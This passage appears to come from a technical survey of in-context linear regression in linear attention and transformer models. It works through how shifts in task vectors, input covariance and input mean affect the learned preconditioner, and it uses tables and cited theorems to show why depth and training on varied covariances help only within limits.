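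The formula for A shows what to expect. Let d = 20 and N = 40, and suppose the training task vectors have variance 1.9 in ten directions and 0.1 in the other ten. The layer recovers 78% of w along the strong directions and 17% along the weak ones. On long test prompts this gives the following relative errors:

| Test task vectors | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Only in the strong directions | 0.05 |
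| Equal variance in all directions | 0.37 |
| Only in the weak directions | 0.70 |

Training on task vectors with equal variance in all directions gives 0.12 in every row. So a mismatch between training and test tasks can do considerable harm at ordinary prompt lengths. But with 4,000 examples in each training prompt instead of 40, the error in the weak directions drops to 0.2%, because the layer no longer needs to shrink its estimates much. The error persists at every prompt length only if some direction has no variance in training.

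Letey and colleagues turn this into a measure of misalignment by splitting the error into a part that depends on C_test only through its trace and a misalignment part equal to tr(C_test K)/d. The matrix K depends on the training set-up. It has the same eigenvectors as C_train, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so it is largest in the directions where training tasks varied least. They prove this ordering when P exceeds d² and support it numerically otherwise. With unlimited training data, the eigenvalue of K along a direction where training tasks have variance c is the squared shortfall there, (t/(c + t))², with t = tr(C_train)/N for noiseless labels. With limited data, K also depends on how well C_train can be estimated from k task vectors and P prompts.

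More training tasks therefore don't always help. In simulations with d = 120, increasing k reduced the error when the test tasks had the same covariance as the training tasks. When the test tasks lay along directions that were weak in training, the error could rise with k.

Training on a different task distribution from the one used at test can even lower the test error. If k is small, it can help to concentrate the training tasks on fewer directions than the test tasks use, because the layer then learns those directions well instead of learning all of them badly. This advantage shrinks as k grows, and too much concentration raises the error.

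Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer softmax transformer with d = 20 and varied C_test. Their measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors, while a much simpler measure, the trace of C_test C_train⁻¹, reached 0.96. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that task alignment matters in a nonlinear model, but weaker evidence that predicting the errors requires the finite-data corrections in K.

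The extreme case is a set of training tasks confined to a subspace. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* studies task vectors drawn from several low-dimensional subspaces. With long enough prompts, the optimal linear attention layer has no excess error on any w in their combined span, even on mixtures that had zero probability in training. But if the test subspace is tilted out of that span by an angle θ, the layer fails to explain a fraction sin²θ of the label variance (a quarter at 30 degrees), however long the prompts are. Experiments with a six-layer GPT-2 model showed the same pattern.

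### Larger models can specialise more

A layer of the form x_qᵀAb is robust in a way that a full transformer is not. Replacing the task vector w with −w flips the sign of the layer's error and leaves the squared error unchanged. Training on task vectors from only one hemisphere therefore gives the same best A as training on the whole sphere.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on ten-layer GPT-2-style models with d = 10. They drew training task vectors from a cap of the unit sphere and tested the models on vectors from the rest of the sphere. Models trained on caps with a half-angle below about 120 degrees (a hemisphere has 90) did well inside the cap and worse outside it, while those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere. With label noise of variance 0.25, the threshold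 rose to about 135 degrees.

On short prompts from inside the cap, the specialised models beat OLS because they could use the prior information that w lay there. A single linear layer has few ways to store such information, which limits both how much it can gain from a narrow task distribution and how much it loses when the tasks change.

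## What goes wrong when the input covariance changes?

New task vectors do little harm because Γ⁻¹ nearly cancels the covariance of the prompt's inputs. If the test inputs have a different covariance, Λ′, the two no longer cancel. In a long test prompt S tends to Λ′, and if the training prompts were long too, Γ is close to Λ, so the prediction tends to

x_qᵀ Λ⁻¹ Λ′ w

The correct prediction is still x_qᵀw, but the layer in effect applies the task vector Λ⁻¹Λ′w to the query. This vector equals w for every w only when Λ′ = Λ.

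For example, with w = (2, −1) and the query (3, 2) from the hand-worked prompt, the correct label is 4. A layer trained with identity covariance receives a long prompt whose inputs have variances 4 and 1/4. Its estimate of w is (8, −0.25), four times too large in the first entry and four times too small in the second, so the layer predicts 23.5.

### The error formula

The error on one query is x_qᵀ(Λ⁻¹Λ′ − I)w. Squaring it and averaging over w ~ N(0, I) replaces wwᵀ with the identity. Averaging over x_q ~ N(0, Λ′) then replaces x_q x_qᵀ with Λ′, and the result is

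error = tr[(Λ⁻¹Λ′ − I)ᵀ Λ′ (Λ⁻¹Λ′ − I)]

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derive a more general version that allows several layers and task vectors with any covariance. With one layer and w drawn from N(0, I), it reduces to this formula, up to the scaling of the labels.

The formula is easiest to read when Λ and Λ′ have the same eigenvectors. If a direction has variance λ in training and λ′ at test, it contributes

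λ′ (λ′/λ − 1)²

to the error. The zero predictor's error in that direction is λ′, so (λ′/λ − 1)² is the layer's relative error there. A 10% change in variance costs only 1%. If the variance falls, the relative error stays below 1 however far it falls, because the layer's estimate just shrinks toward zero. If the variance more than doubles, the relative error exceeds 1, and it has no upper limit.

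The threshold of 2 comes from gradient descent. The layer takes one step from v = 0, with a step size of 1/λ in this direction, on a loss whose curvature is λ′. The step lands on w when λ′/λ is 1. When the ratio is 2, it overshoots to 2w, which is as far from w as the starting point. Gradient descent with a fixed step size diverges under the same condition, when step size times curvature exceeds 2.

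### Why more test examples don't help

For a prompt of finite length, the calculation needs the second moment of S again, this time with Λ′ and M in place of Λ and N. For any symmetric preconditioner A,

error = tr[(AΛ′ − I)ᵀ Λ′ (AΛ′ − I)] + (1/M) tr[Λ′ A (Λ′² + tr(Λ′) Λ′) A]

M appears only in the second term, which is the variance from estimating Λ′ with a finite number of examples. Adding examples shrinks that term but doesn't change the first. The estimator is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it converges to the wrong vector even with unlimited data.

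Noise in the examples' labels again adds only to the second term, so its effect also disappears in long prompts. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) derive an error formula of the same form for an approximation to softmax attention. They let the dimension and the prompt length grow together, so the Λ′² part of the 1/M term drops out because the trace part is much larger.

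### Scaling the inputs

If every input is multiplied by c, the covariance becomes Λ′ = c²Λ. Both b and S are also multiplied by c², so OLS still recovers w. But the layer multiplies b by the old Λ⁻¹ and gets c²w.

Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that covariate shift makes the layer fail. When the inputs are scaled by c, the layer predicts c² times the correct answer, so its relative squared error is (c² − 1)². Doubling the inputs gives an error of 9, and tripling them gives 64. The layer is worse than always predicting zero once c² exceeds 2, which happens when the inputs grow by more than about 41%. Halving the inputs gives a smaller error of 0.56, but the layer then predicts only a quarter of the correct answer.

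### Stretching and rotating

Suppose training used Λ = I and the test covariance is Λ′ = diag(4, 1/4). The direction whose variance grew to 4 contributes 4·(4 − 1)² = 36 to the error, and the direction whose variance shrank to 1/4 contributes 0.25·(0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.14. The total is about 36.1, almost all of it from the first direction, compared with 4.25 for the zero predictor.

Suppose training used Λ = diag(4, 1) and the test covariance is Λ′ = diag(1, 4). This change rotates the input distribution by 90 degrees and leaves the covariance's eigenvalues, trace and condition number the same. The first direction contributes 1·(1/4 − 1)² ≈ 0.56 to the error and the second contributes 4·(4 − 1)² = 36, for a total of about 36.6, compared with 5 for the zero predictor.

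Adding the finite-prompt term gives these errors, still for a layer trained on very long prompts:

| | Stretch: I to diag(4, 1/4) | Rotation: diag(4, 1) to diag(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, M = 10 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Layer, M = 100 | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| Layer, M = 1,000 | 36.3 | 36.7 |
| Layer, limit | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| Zero predictor | 4.25 | 5 |
| OLS | 0 | 0 |

Rotations smaller than 90 degrees also increase the error. For an angle θ, the formula gives a long-prompt error of 11.25 sin²θ + 25.3 sin⁴θ. This is 0.36 at 10 degrees, 4.4 at 30 degrees and 12 at 45 degrees, and it passes the zero predictor's error of 5 at about 32 degrees. In a similar test in more dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues rotated the covariance by increasing amounts in a random direction and found that the loss rose with the amount of rotation.

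At angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the layer also mixes the coordinates. After a turn of 45 degrees, Λ′ has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so the two coordinates of an input are positively correlated. If w = (1, 0), the label depends only on the first coordinate, but because of this correlation, the average of the label times the second coordinate is 1.5 instead of 0. The layer's estimate of w is (0.625, 1.5), which gives the irrelevant coordinate the larger weight. OLS removes the effect of the correlation when it multiplies by S⁻¹.

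Scaling or rotating the inputs doesn't change their condition number κ, so comparing κ for the training and test inputs would miss both problems. The error depends on Λ⁻¹Λ′, which compares the two covariances direction by direction.

### What a single correction factor can fix

A pure change of scale is the easiest of these shifts to repair, because dividing the layer's output by c² restores the right answer. Demir and Doğan study a version of this correction that uses the attention temperature, which divides the attention scores before the softmax. In their approximate softmax model, trained with identity covariance and tested with covariance aI, the best temperature approaches a as prompts get longer.

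Multiplying the output by a single number does not fully correct for a rotation. In the 90-degree example, a factor of 0.25 is close to the best choice, and it lowers the long-prompt error from 36.6 to about 0.88. The corrected layer gets w about right along the second direction but recovers only 6% of it along the first. Choosing the factor also requires some knowledge of Λ′, which someone has to estimate separately because the trained layer does not make this adjustment itself.

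### Longer training prompts can make the failure worse

All the errors so far assume very long training prompts. Training on short prompts gives the layer A = Γ⁻¹, which is smaller than Λ⁻¹, and this shrinkage partly offsets an increase in variance. In the 90-degree rotation, a layer trained on ten-example prompts has an error of 9.6 on long test prompts. Training on 100-example prompts raises the error to 31.3, and it approaches 36.6 as the training prompts get longer. Longer training prompts therefore bring the layer closer to OLS on inputs with the training covariance but make it much less accurate on the rotated inputs.

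The 20-dimensional layer from earlier, trained with Λ = I and N = 40, has A = 0.656·I. On a long prompt with inputs scaled by c, its answer is 0.656c² times the correct one. This layer becomes worse than the zero predictor at c² = 3.05 instead of 2, and doubling the inputs gives a relative error of 2.6 instead of 9. Its long-prompt error would vanish only if the inputs were about 23% larger, because the change of scale would then cancel the shrinkage (0.656·1.23² ≈ 1).

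### Shifting the mean

The inputs have had mean zero so far. Suppose the test inputs come from N(μ, Λ′) instead, while the labels are still w·x. The layer doesn't subtract the mean, and S is an average of x_i x_iᵀ, so in a long prompt S tends to the second-moment matrix

Λ′ + μμᵀ

This matrix replaces Λ′ everywhere in the long-prompt formula, including in the average over the query, because the query has the same mean. A change of mean therefore affects the layer in the same way as a change of covariance that makes the variance along μ much larger.

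*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) compares larger models under a shift of this kind. The training inputs came from N(0, I) with d = 10, and the test inputs had a mean of 2 in every coordinate (a "mild" shift) or 4 (a "severe" one). A non-zero mean μ adds μμᵀ to the second-moment matrix. The only non-zero eigenvalue of μμᵀ is ‖μ‖², which is 40 for the mild shift and 160 for the severe one, so one eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix rises from 1 to 41 or 161 while the other nine stay at 1.

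For a linear layer trained on long prompts, the long-prompt errors would be:

| Mean of every coordinate | Largest eigenvalue | Layer's error | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 41 | 65,600 | 50 |
| 4 | 161 | 4,121,600 | 170 |

The layer's estimate of w is correct in nine directions and 41 or 161 times too large in the tenth. Every query has a large component in that tenth direction because the queries have shifted with the examples. With d = 10, the layer does worse than always predicting zero once the mean of each coordinate reaches about 0.45, which is less than half a standard deviation and far below even the shift that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call mild. The overestimate also grows with dimension, because a mean of m in every coordinate adds dm² to the eigenvalue in that direction.

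Unlike a change of covariance, a change of mean is simple to correct. Subtracting the prompt's average input from every input, and its average label from every label, brings S back to Λ′. Demir and Doğan's attention model does this centring as part of its normalisation, so it is robust to a shifted mean. It is still sensitive to a changed covariance because its weights contain the inverse of the training covariance.

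### Matching least squares without running it

On long prompts from the training distribution, the layer and OLS give nearly the same answers. The layer computes x_qᵀΛ⁻¹b and OLS computes x_qᵀS⁻¹b, and S is almost equal to Λ when the prompt is long. A test on inputs with a different covariance would distinguish the two procedures, but more tests on the same distribution would not, however many new task vectors they used. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the scaling example that the layer's predictions can look like those of OLS even though the algorithm is different.

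Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) distinguish two kinds of in-context learning in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. In-distribution in-context learning means accurate predictions on prompts like those in training. Distribution-independent in-context learning means accurate predictions for any query, given any set of examples that determines the function. OLS meets the distribution-independent standard for linear functions. The linear layer fails that standard, but it approaches the in-distribution one as prompts get longer.

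The distinction matters because several early papers compared transformers with OLS mainly by their errors. The GPT-2-style model in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* stayed accurate on task vectors three times longer. When Garg and colleagues made the inputs three times larger instead, its error on 40-example prompts rose to 0.58, about 20 times the error with the longer task vectors. Both changes triple every label, so label size can't explain the difference. A model running OLS would have had no error in either test.

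Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, make the same argument with a more extreme shift. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional inputs confined to a random ten-dimensional subspace. The models did well on new prompts from that subspace, but their errors were much larger on prompts from the orthogonal subspace or the full space. Given enough examples, OLS solves both problems exactly. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports similar brittleness in a 12-layer transformer when the distribution of the regression targets changed. That test left the spectra of the input matrices unchanged, so gradient descent should have worked as well as before.

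Hill and colleagues also point out that, even on familiar inputs, OLS has an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once there are enough examples. This is weaker evidence than the failure on new subspaces, which is harder to attribute to limited precision. With noiseless labels, the error of OLS is zero apart from rounding, so even a network that approximated OLS well would have an error orders of magnitude larger.

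These experiments rule out exact OLS, but they don't identify what the transformers do instead. The transformers could, for example, be running an iterative solver such as gradient descent with a fixed step size, which is a valid regression algorithm but fails when the inputs are large enough. Naim and colleagues trace their transformers' failures to causes that the linear layer doesn't have, including a final normalisation step that limits how large a prediction can be. Theorem 4.1 gives the linear layer's weights, which contain a fixed matrix where OLS would compute S⁻¹, so we don't need to infer its algorithm from its errors.

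### The objection that training never required more

Every training prompt had the same input covariance, so training never required the layer to handle another. Zhang and colleagues make this point to explain a failure that may look surprising in a model trained on linear regression. Bordelon and colleagues likewise describe the trained solution as specialised to the training covariance, which the model has memorised. Given one gradient step and a fixed Λ, storing Λ⁻¹ is the best that training can do, so the failure isn't a sign that optimisation went wrong.

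The objection is not quite right for a more flexible model. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz prove that if labels are noiseless and w comes from N(0, I), the predictor with the lowest possible population loss is OLS, which uses the shortest w that fits the examples when there are too few to determine w. This holds for almost every prompt that training could produce. Gaussian inputs can take any value, so those prompts include ones that look as if someone had doubled all the inputs. Strictly speaking, a model with the lowest possible loss would have to get those right as well.

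But such prompts are too rare in training to have any practical influence. With d = 20, N = 40 and identity covariance, the labelled inputs contain 800 numbers whose average square is close to 1. Doubling the inputs raises that average to about 4. The probability that an ordinary training prompt has an average square of 4 or more is below 10⁻²⁸⁰, and Garg and colleagues' training run contained 32 million prompts. A model could therefore be arbitrarily bad on doubled inputs without measurably increasing its training loss. Its behaviour on those inputs depends on what Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call inductive biases, the tendencies that come from the architecture, the optimiser and the loss function.

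When training inputs are confined to a subspace, as in the experiment by Hill and colleagues, the loss does not constrain the model's predictions for inputs outside it. In the differential equations for training the linear layer, every term that could change A along a direction with zero variance contains a factor of zero, so the weights for that direction keep their initial values. If those values are small, the layer predicts roughly 0 for prompts from the orthogonal subspace, which is no better than the zero predictor. On long prompts from the full space, it would recover about half of w.

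The objection explains why the layer fails, but anyone using the trained layer still needs to know whether the new inputs resemble the training inputs, which isn't necessary with OLS. The objection also suggests varying the covariance from one training prompt to the next, although a single layer would still use the same matrix A for every prompt.

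## Does training on many covariances repair a single layer?

If a layer fails because every training prompt had the same covariance, the obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. Varying only the tasks isn't enough. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) trained a linear transformer on diverse tasks with ten-dimensional inputs. Changing the task distribution at test time hardly affected the model's error on long prompts, but it still failed when the input covariance changed.

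Zhang and colleagues gave every training prompt its own covariance. This greatly reduces the layer's error on new covariances, but some error remains however long the prompts are, even when the test covariances come from the training distribution.

### Theorem 4.5

For each training prompt τ, Zhang and colleagues draw d positive numbers λ_1, ..., λ_d independently and form the covariance matrix Λ_τ = diag(λ_1, ..., λ_d). They then draw the labelled inputs and the query from N(0, Λ_τ), and w from N(0, I) as before. The input distribution has a different shape in each prompt, but its axes always line up with the coordinate axes.

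The best preconditioner comes from averaging the earlier error formula over the covariances. For a diagonal A with entries a_i, the result is

error = Σ_i ( a_i² E[Γ_i λ_i²] − 2a_i E[λ_i²] + E[λ_i] )

where Γ_i is the i-th diagonal entry of Γ_τ, the earlier matrix Γ with Λ_τ in place of Λ. Each term in the sum is a parabola in a_i, with its lowest point at E[λ_i²]/E[Γ_i λ_i²]. In matrix form,

A = [E Γ_τ Λ_τ²]⁻¹ E[Λ_τ²]

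Theorem 4.5 proves that gradient flow on the population loss converges to a global minimum with this A. If every prompt has the same covariance, the formula reduces to Γ⁻¹.

As training prompts get longer, a_i approaches E[λ_i²]/E[λ_i³]. This is smaller than the inverse of the average variance, 1/E[λ_i], because overshooting in a high-variance direction increases the loss more than undershooting in a low-variance one.

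The theorem assumes that the third moments E[λ_i³] are finite. If rare, very large variances made E[λ_i³] infinite, any non-zero a_i would give an infinite expected error, so the best layer would output 0 in direction i.

The proof also requires diagonal covariances. The training equations then separate, so each off-diagonal entry of the weights shrinks toward zero and each diagonal entry has its own target. Zhang and colleagues derive the averaged equations for general covariances but prove convergence only for diagonal ones. The starting weights have the same form as in Theorem 4.1, but the bound on σ involves averages over the covariances.

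### Why the layer fails on its own training distribution

Take a long test prompt whose covariance Λ_new comes from the training distribution. The layer's prediction tends to

x_qᵀ A Λ_new w

The layer's prediction is correct for every query and every w only if A is the inverse of Λ_new. But A is the same for all prompts, so it can be the inverse of at most one covariance.

The layer is limited by the form of its predictor. Every training prompt had a different covariance, and the optimiser reached a global minimum, so neither a lack of variety in training nor a failure of optimisation explains the limitation.

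Substituting the best a_i into the error formula gives the size of the remaining error. For long training and test prompts, the relative squared error in a direction with random variance λ is

1 − (E λ²)² / (E λ · E λ³)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this error is zero only if λ is the same in every prompt. Small variations in λ cause little error. The relative error is 5% if λ is equally likely to be 3 or 5, and 11% if it is equally likely to be 1 or 4.

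### The exponential example

Zhang and colleagues work out a case with much more variation, in which each variance λ_i follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most are below 1, but about 5% are above 3. Since E λ² = 2 and E λ³ = 6, the layer learns A = I/3 when the training prompts are long.

On a long test prompt, the layer's estimate of the i-th entry of w is λ_i/3 times the true value. The estimate is within 10% of the true value only when λ_i is between 2.7 and 3.3, which happens in just 3% of draws. Zhang and colleagues hold the query and w fixed and average the prediction over the test covariance. This average is a third of the correct answer, because λ_i averages 1.

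The layer's squared error as a fraction of the zero predictor's is also a third, because 1 − 2²/(1·6) = 1/3. The earlier figure is instead the fraction of the correct answer that the layer gives on average.

If the layer always gave a third of the correct answer, its relative squared error would be (2/3)² = 4/9. The actual error is lower because the query comes from the same distribution as the labelled inputs, so it tends to have large components in high-variance directions, where the layer recovers more of w. If we weight each direction by its variance, the layer recovers two thirds of w on average. The missing third contributes 1/9 to the relative error, and the variation of λ_i/3 around its weighted average contributes the other 2/9.

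Both figures equal 1/3 by coincidence. If each variance were the sum of two independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, the average prediction would be half the correct answer and the relative squared error would be 1/4.

The average prediction is also a poor guide to improving the layer. Tripling the layer's output would make the average exactly right but raise the relative squared error from 1/3 to 3. The trained layer underestimates on average because this limits the error when a variance is large.

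All the figures above assume long prompts. With d = 20 and 40 examples per training prompt, the formula gives A = 0.276·I. The relative error is then 0.45 on 40-example test prompts and 0.35 on very long ones, so most of the error would remain even with unlimited test examples.

### What the layer gains and what it gives up

An error of 1/3 is a failure compared with OLS, which has no error here, but it is a large improvement on training with a single covariance. The table compares a layer trained with identity covariance (A = I) with one trained with exponential variances (A = I/3). The entries are relative squared errors for long prompts, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in every row.

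| Test inputs | Trained on identity covariance | Trained on exponential variances |
|---|---|---|
| Identity covariance | 0 | 0.44 |
| New exponential variances | 3 | 0.33 |
| Exponential variances, times 4 | 81 | 6.3 |
| Exponential variances, times 9 | 451 | 43 |

Training on varied covariances makes the second layer less accurate on the identity covariance but better than the zero predictor on exponential variances. The last two rows use the scale factors that Zhang and colleagues chose for testing GPT-2-style transformers. In these rows, varied training cuts the error by more than a factor of ten, but the layer is still far worse than the zero predictor.

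There is a general rule behind this. Let ε be the relative error on the training distribution for long prompts. If every test variance is s times larger than in training, the relative error becomes

1 − s(2 − s)(1 − ε)

This exceeds 1 whenever s is above 2, whatever distribution of covariances the layer was trained on. The threshold was also 2 for a layer trained on one covariance, where ε = 0. Training on a wider range of variances can make given test inputs less unusual, but doubling all the variances in the new training distribution again makes the layer's error equal to the zero predictor's.

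### Covariances with random directions

With diagonal covariances, the layer can still store useful information about individual coordinates. If the first coordinate usually has a variance near 4 and the second a variance near 1, the two entries of A will differ accordingly.

Bordelon and colleagues study a setting in which the layer can't do this. Each prompt has covariance OΛOᵀ, where Λ is fixed and O is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) drawn uniformly at random for each prompt. The eigenvalues are therefore the same in every prompt, but the eigenvectors point in random directions. If the eigenvalues are unequal, no fixed matrix can whiten the inputs of every prompt, meaning transform them to have equal variance in every direction.

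Bordelon and colleagues prove that gradient flow starting from A = 0 keeps A a multiple of the identity, A = γI, throughout training. When A has this form, the gradient is an average of matrices OCOᵀ over all O, where C doesn't depend on O. By symmetry, this average is also a multiple of the identity, so a gradient step changes only γ.

With one layer, long prompts and w drawn from N(0, I), γ follows the equation

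dγ/dt = tr(Λ²) − γ tr(Λ³)

up to a constant factor, and it settles at γ = tr(Λ²)/tr(Λ³). The layer therefore takes a plain gradient step with a single step size for all directions.

No matrix A achieves a lower loss than the best multiple of the identity. The one-layer loss is convex in A, and rotating A doesn't change it because the training covariances are equally likely to have any orientation. Averaging any A over all rotations therefore gives a multiple of the identity whose loss is no higher.

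This derivation assumes that A is trained directly. Bordelon and colleagues also train the input, key, query and value weights separately. They start these weights from small values and keep the weights that read and write the labels fixed. In that case γ is the fifth power of the trained weights' common size, because A contains five factors of them. Training starts more slowly but ends at the same γ.

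### The best error with two eigenvalues

Suppose Λ has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The best step size is γ = (16 + 1)/(64 + 1) ≈ 0.262. Along the wide direction the layer recovers 4γ, or 105%, of w, and along the narrow direction only 26%. Its error on long prompts is

4(1 − 4γ)² + (1 − γ)² ≈ 0.55

which is 11% of the zero predictor's error of 5. The best step size for the wide direction alone would be 1/4, and for the narrow direction it would be 1. The compromise is close to 1/4 because most of the label variance comes from the wide direction.

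A layer trained only on diag(4, 1), without rotations, has no error on that covariance. When the test covariance is rotated by a random angle, the layer's average error is 15.1, three times the zero predictor's. The layer trained on random rotations has an error of 0.55 at every angle, including when the covariance is not rotated.

The relative error depends on how many directions are wide and how many are narrow, as these examples for long prompts show:

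| Eigenvalues | Step size γ | w recovered, wide | w recovered, narrow | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.262 | 105% | 26% | 0.11 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.010 | 100% | 1% | 0.01 |
| One of 10, nineteen of 1 | 0.117 | 117% | 12% | 0.52 |

In the second row, the layer has learned almost nothing about w in the narrow direction. The result looks good only because that direction contributes so little to the labels. In the third row, the narrow directions together contribute about two thirds of the label variance, so neglecting them hurts the predictions much more.

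These errors come from the spread of the eigenvalues and would vanish if the eigenvalues were all equal. *Echo* (2026) similarly proves that linear attention without a preconditioner is close to ridge regression exactly when the matrix of summed input products, which is S up to scaling, is close to a multiple of the identity.

### No training distribution removes the limit

No choice of training covariances repairs a single linear attention layer. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning with Task Diversity* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves a lemma that holds whatever the layer's weights are. For any noiseless prompt with a non-zero correct answer, multiplying the labelled inputs and their labels by some number between 1 and 2 leaves the layer's prediction wrong by at least a quarter of the correct answer.

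In the one-layer model that Gatmiry and colleagues study, only the labelled examples contribute to the attention sum. Doubling their inputs also doubles their labels, so the prediction quadruples. The correct answer stays the same because the query and w haven't changed. If the original prediction was at least 75% of the correct answer, the new one is at least 300% of it. The layer must therefore be wrong by at least a quarter of the correct answer on one of the two prompts. This holds for any weights, so no choice of training data, loss function or optimiser can avoid it.

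For a single direction whose variance can lie anywhere between α and β, the step size with the smallest worst-case error is 2/(α + β). With this step size, the estimate of w on long prompts is off by a fraction (β − α)/(β + α) of the correct value at both ends of the range. This error is 50% if β is three times α and 98% if β is a hundred times α.

In some problems, changing the task automatically changes the input covariance. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers time series in which each value is w times the previous one plus noise of variance σ². The model has to predict the next value, and w differs between tasks. Over a long series, the values have variance σ²/(1 − w²), which is 1.01σ² for w = 0.1 and 5.26σ² for w = 0.9.

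For a simplified single layer of linear attention, Cole and colleagues prove that the worst error over a range of w stays above a positive constant, even as the series grows without limit. They attribute the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results to the layer's stored inverse covariance, which can't suit every w. Their proof covers one-dimensional series, though they expect the result to extend to higher dimensions. The robustness to new task vectors described earlier thus depends on drawing the inputs independently of w, as in the standard training setup.

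Training on many covariances can stop a single layer from memorising one of them and give it the best compromise across their distribution. It can't make A depend on the prompt, because that requires a more capable architecture. In the randomly rotated setting, Bordelon and colleagues find that adding layers reduces the error even when the prompts are infinitely long.

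## Do more layers restore robustness?

Extra layers reduce the error caused by a modest covariance shift but increase the error caused by a large one. Each layer takes another gradient step with a preconditioner that stays fixed after training. In a given direction, the steps converge on w if the test variance is less than twice the variance that the preconditioner cancels. Above that threshold, each step moves the estimate further from w.

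Training on varied covariances helps a deep model more than a single-layer one. But the number of layers needed grows with the range of variances, and layers with separate weights can fit the training covariances but fail badly on others.

### What the second layer does

A single layer takes one gradient step from v = 0, and a second layer of the same form takes the next. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) gives the construction for a looped transformer, which applies one layer several times with the same weights. Each pass subtracts from every example's label the part that the current estimate of w explains. The next pass works on what remains of the labels, while the query's label slot accumulates the negative of the prediction.

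A mask keeps the query out of the sum over examples. With one layer, the mask makes no difference because the query's label slot holds 0. After the first layer, the slot holds a partial prediction, and without the mask the next layer would use that prediction as a label.

The hand-worked prompt had inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), labels 2 and 1, and the query (3, 2), whose correct label is 4. With A = I, the passes go as follows:

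| Pass | Estimate of w | Leftover labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5, −1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.75, −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | (1.5, −0.125) | 0.5, −0.375 | 4.25 |
| 4 | (1.56, −0.31) | 0.44, −0.25 | 4.06 |

After four passes the prediction is nearly right, although the estimate is still far from w = (2, −1). Most of the remaining error in the estimate lies along the direction in which the inputs vary least, and it has little effect on the prediction because this query happens to be almost perpendicular to that direction.

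In general, one step turns an estimate v into v + A(b − Sv). With noiseless labels b = Sw, so the step multiplies the remaining error w − v by I − AS. After L steps from zero the error is (I − AS)^L w, and in a long test prompt it tends to

(I − AΛ′)^L w

Suppose the model trained on long prompts with Λ = I, so that A = I. A direction with test variance λ′ then keeps a fraction (1 − λ′)^(2L) of the zero predictor's squared error:

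| Test variance | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 | 43 million |

The input variance threshold stays at 2 for any number of layers. Doubling every input raises the variance from 1 to 4, which is above the threshold, so a four-layer model's error on doubled inputs is hundreds of times larger than a single layer's.

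### Deep models trained on one covariance

When every training prompt has the same covariance and the prompts are long, a single layer with A = Λ⁻¹ already has no error, and Bordelon and colleagues prove that extra layers gain nothing. A looped model with Λ⁻¹ in every pass also reaches zero loss, but its weights encode the training covariance, just as the single layer's do.

Depth helps when training prompts are short. With Λ = I and two examples per dimension, the eigenvalues of S range from about 0.09 to 2.9 in high dimensions, and no single step size works well for all of them. The best one-layer model has a relative error of 0.33, the best two-layer model has 0.19, and the error tends to zero as L grows. A deep model's good results on short prompts from the training distribution therefore don't show that it is robust to new covariances.

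For a model trained on long prompts with covariance Λ and tested with Λ′, Bordelon and colleagues give the loss at any depth. With w drawn from N(0, I) it is

error = tr[((I − Λ⁻¹Λ′)^L)ᵀ Λ′ (I − Λ⁻¹Λ′)^L]

which is the one-layer formula with the residual raised to the power L. Applied to the earlier rotation example, with Λ = diag(4, 1) and a zero-predictor error of 5, it gives:

| Rotation | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
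|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 30 degrees | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 90 degrees | 36.6 | 324 | 26,244 |

The effect of adding layers changes at about 28 degrees, where the larger eigenvalue of Λ⁻¹Λ′ reaches 2. Below that angle, enough layers remove the error, but above it, the error eventually grows with each added layer.

In the rotation experiment, Bordelon and colleagues found that larger rotations increased the loss at every depth they tried. They call the solution brittle, and the formula supports this for large rotations. But it also implies that a deep model is more robust to small rotations than a shallow one.

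### A window of safe covariances

The looped-transformer paper proves guarantees for the same idea. Training inputs are drawn from N(0, Σ*), where Σ* plays the role of Λ, and w is drawn from N(0, Σ*⁻¹). The paper proves that the global minimum for L loops has a preconditioner close to Σ*⁻¹. For Σ* = I, it also proves that gradient flow comes close to this minimum, which is the first such convergence result for this task beyond one layer.

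Theorem 4.5 of Gatmiry and colleagues then covers any test prompt whose covariance Σ_out satisfies

ζΣ* ≼ Σ_out ≼ (2 − ζ)Σ*

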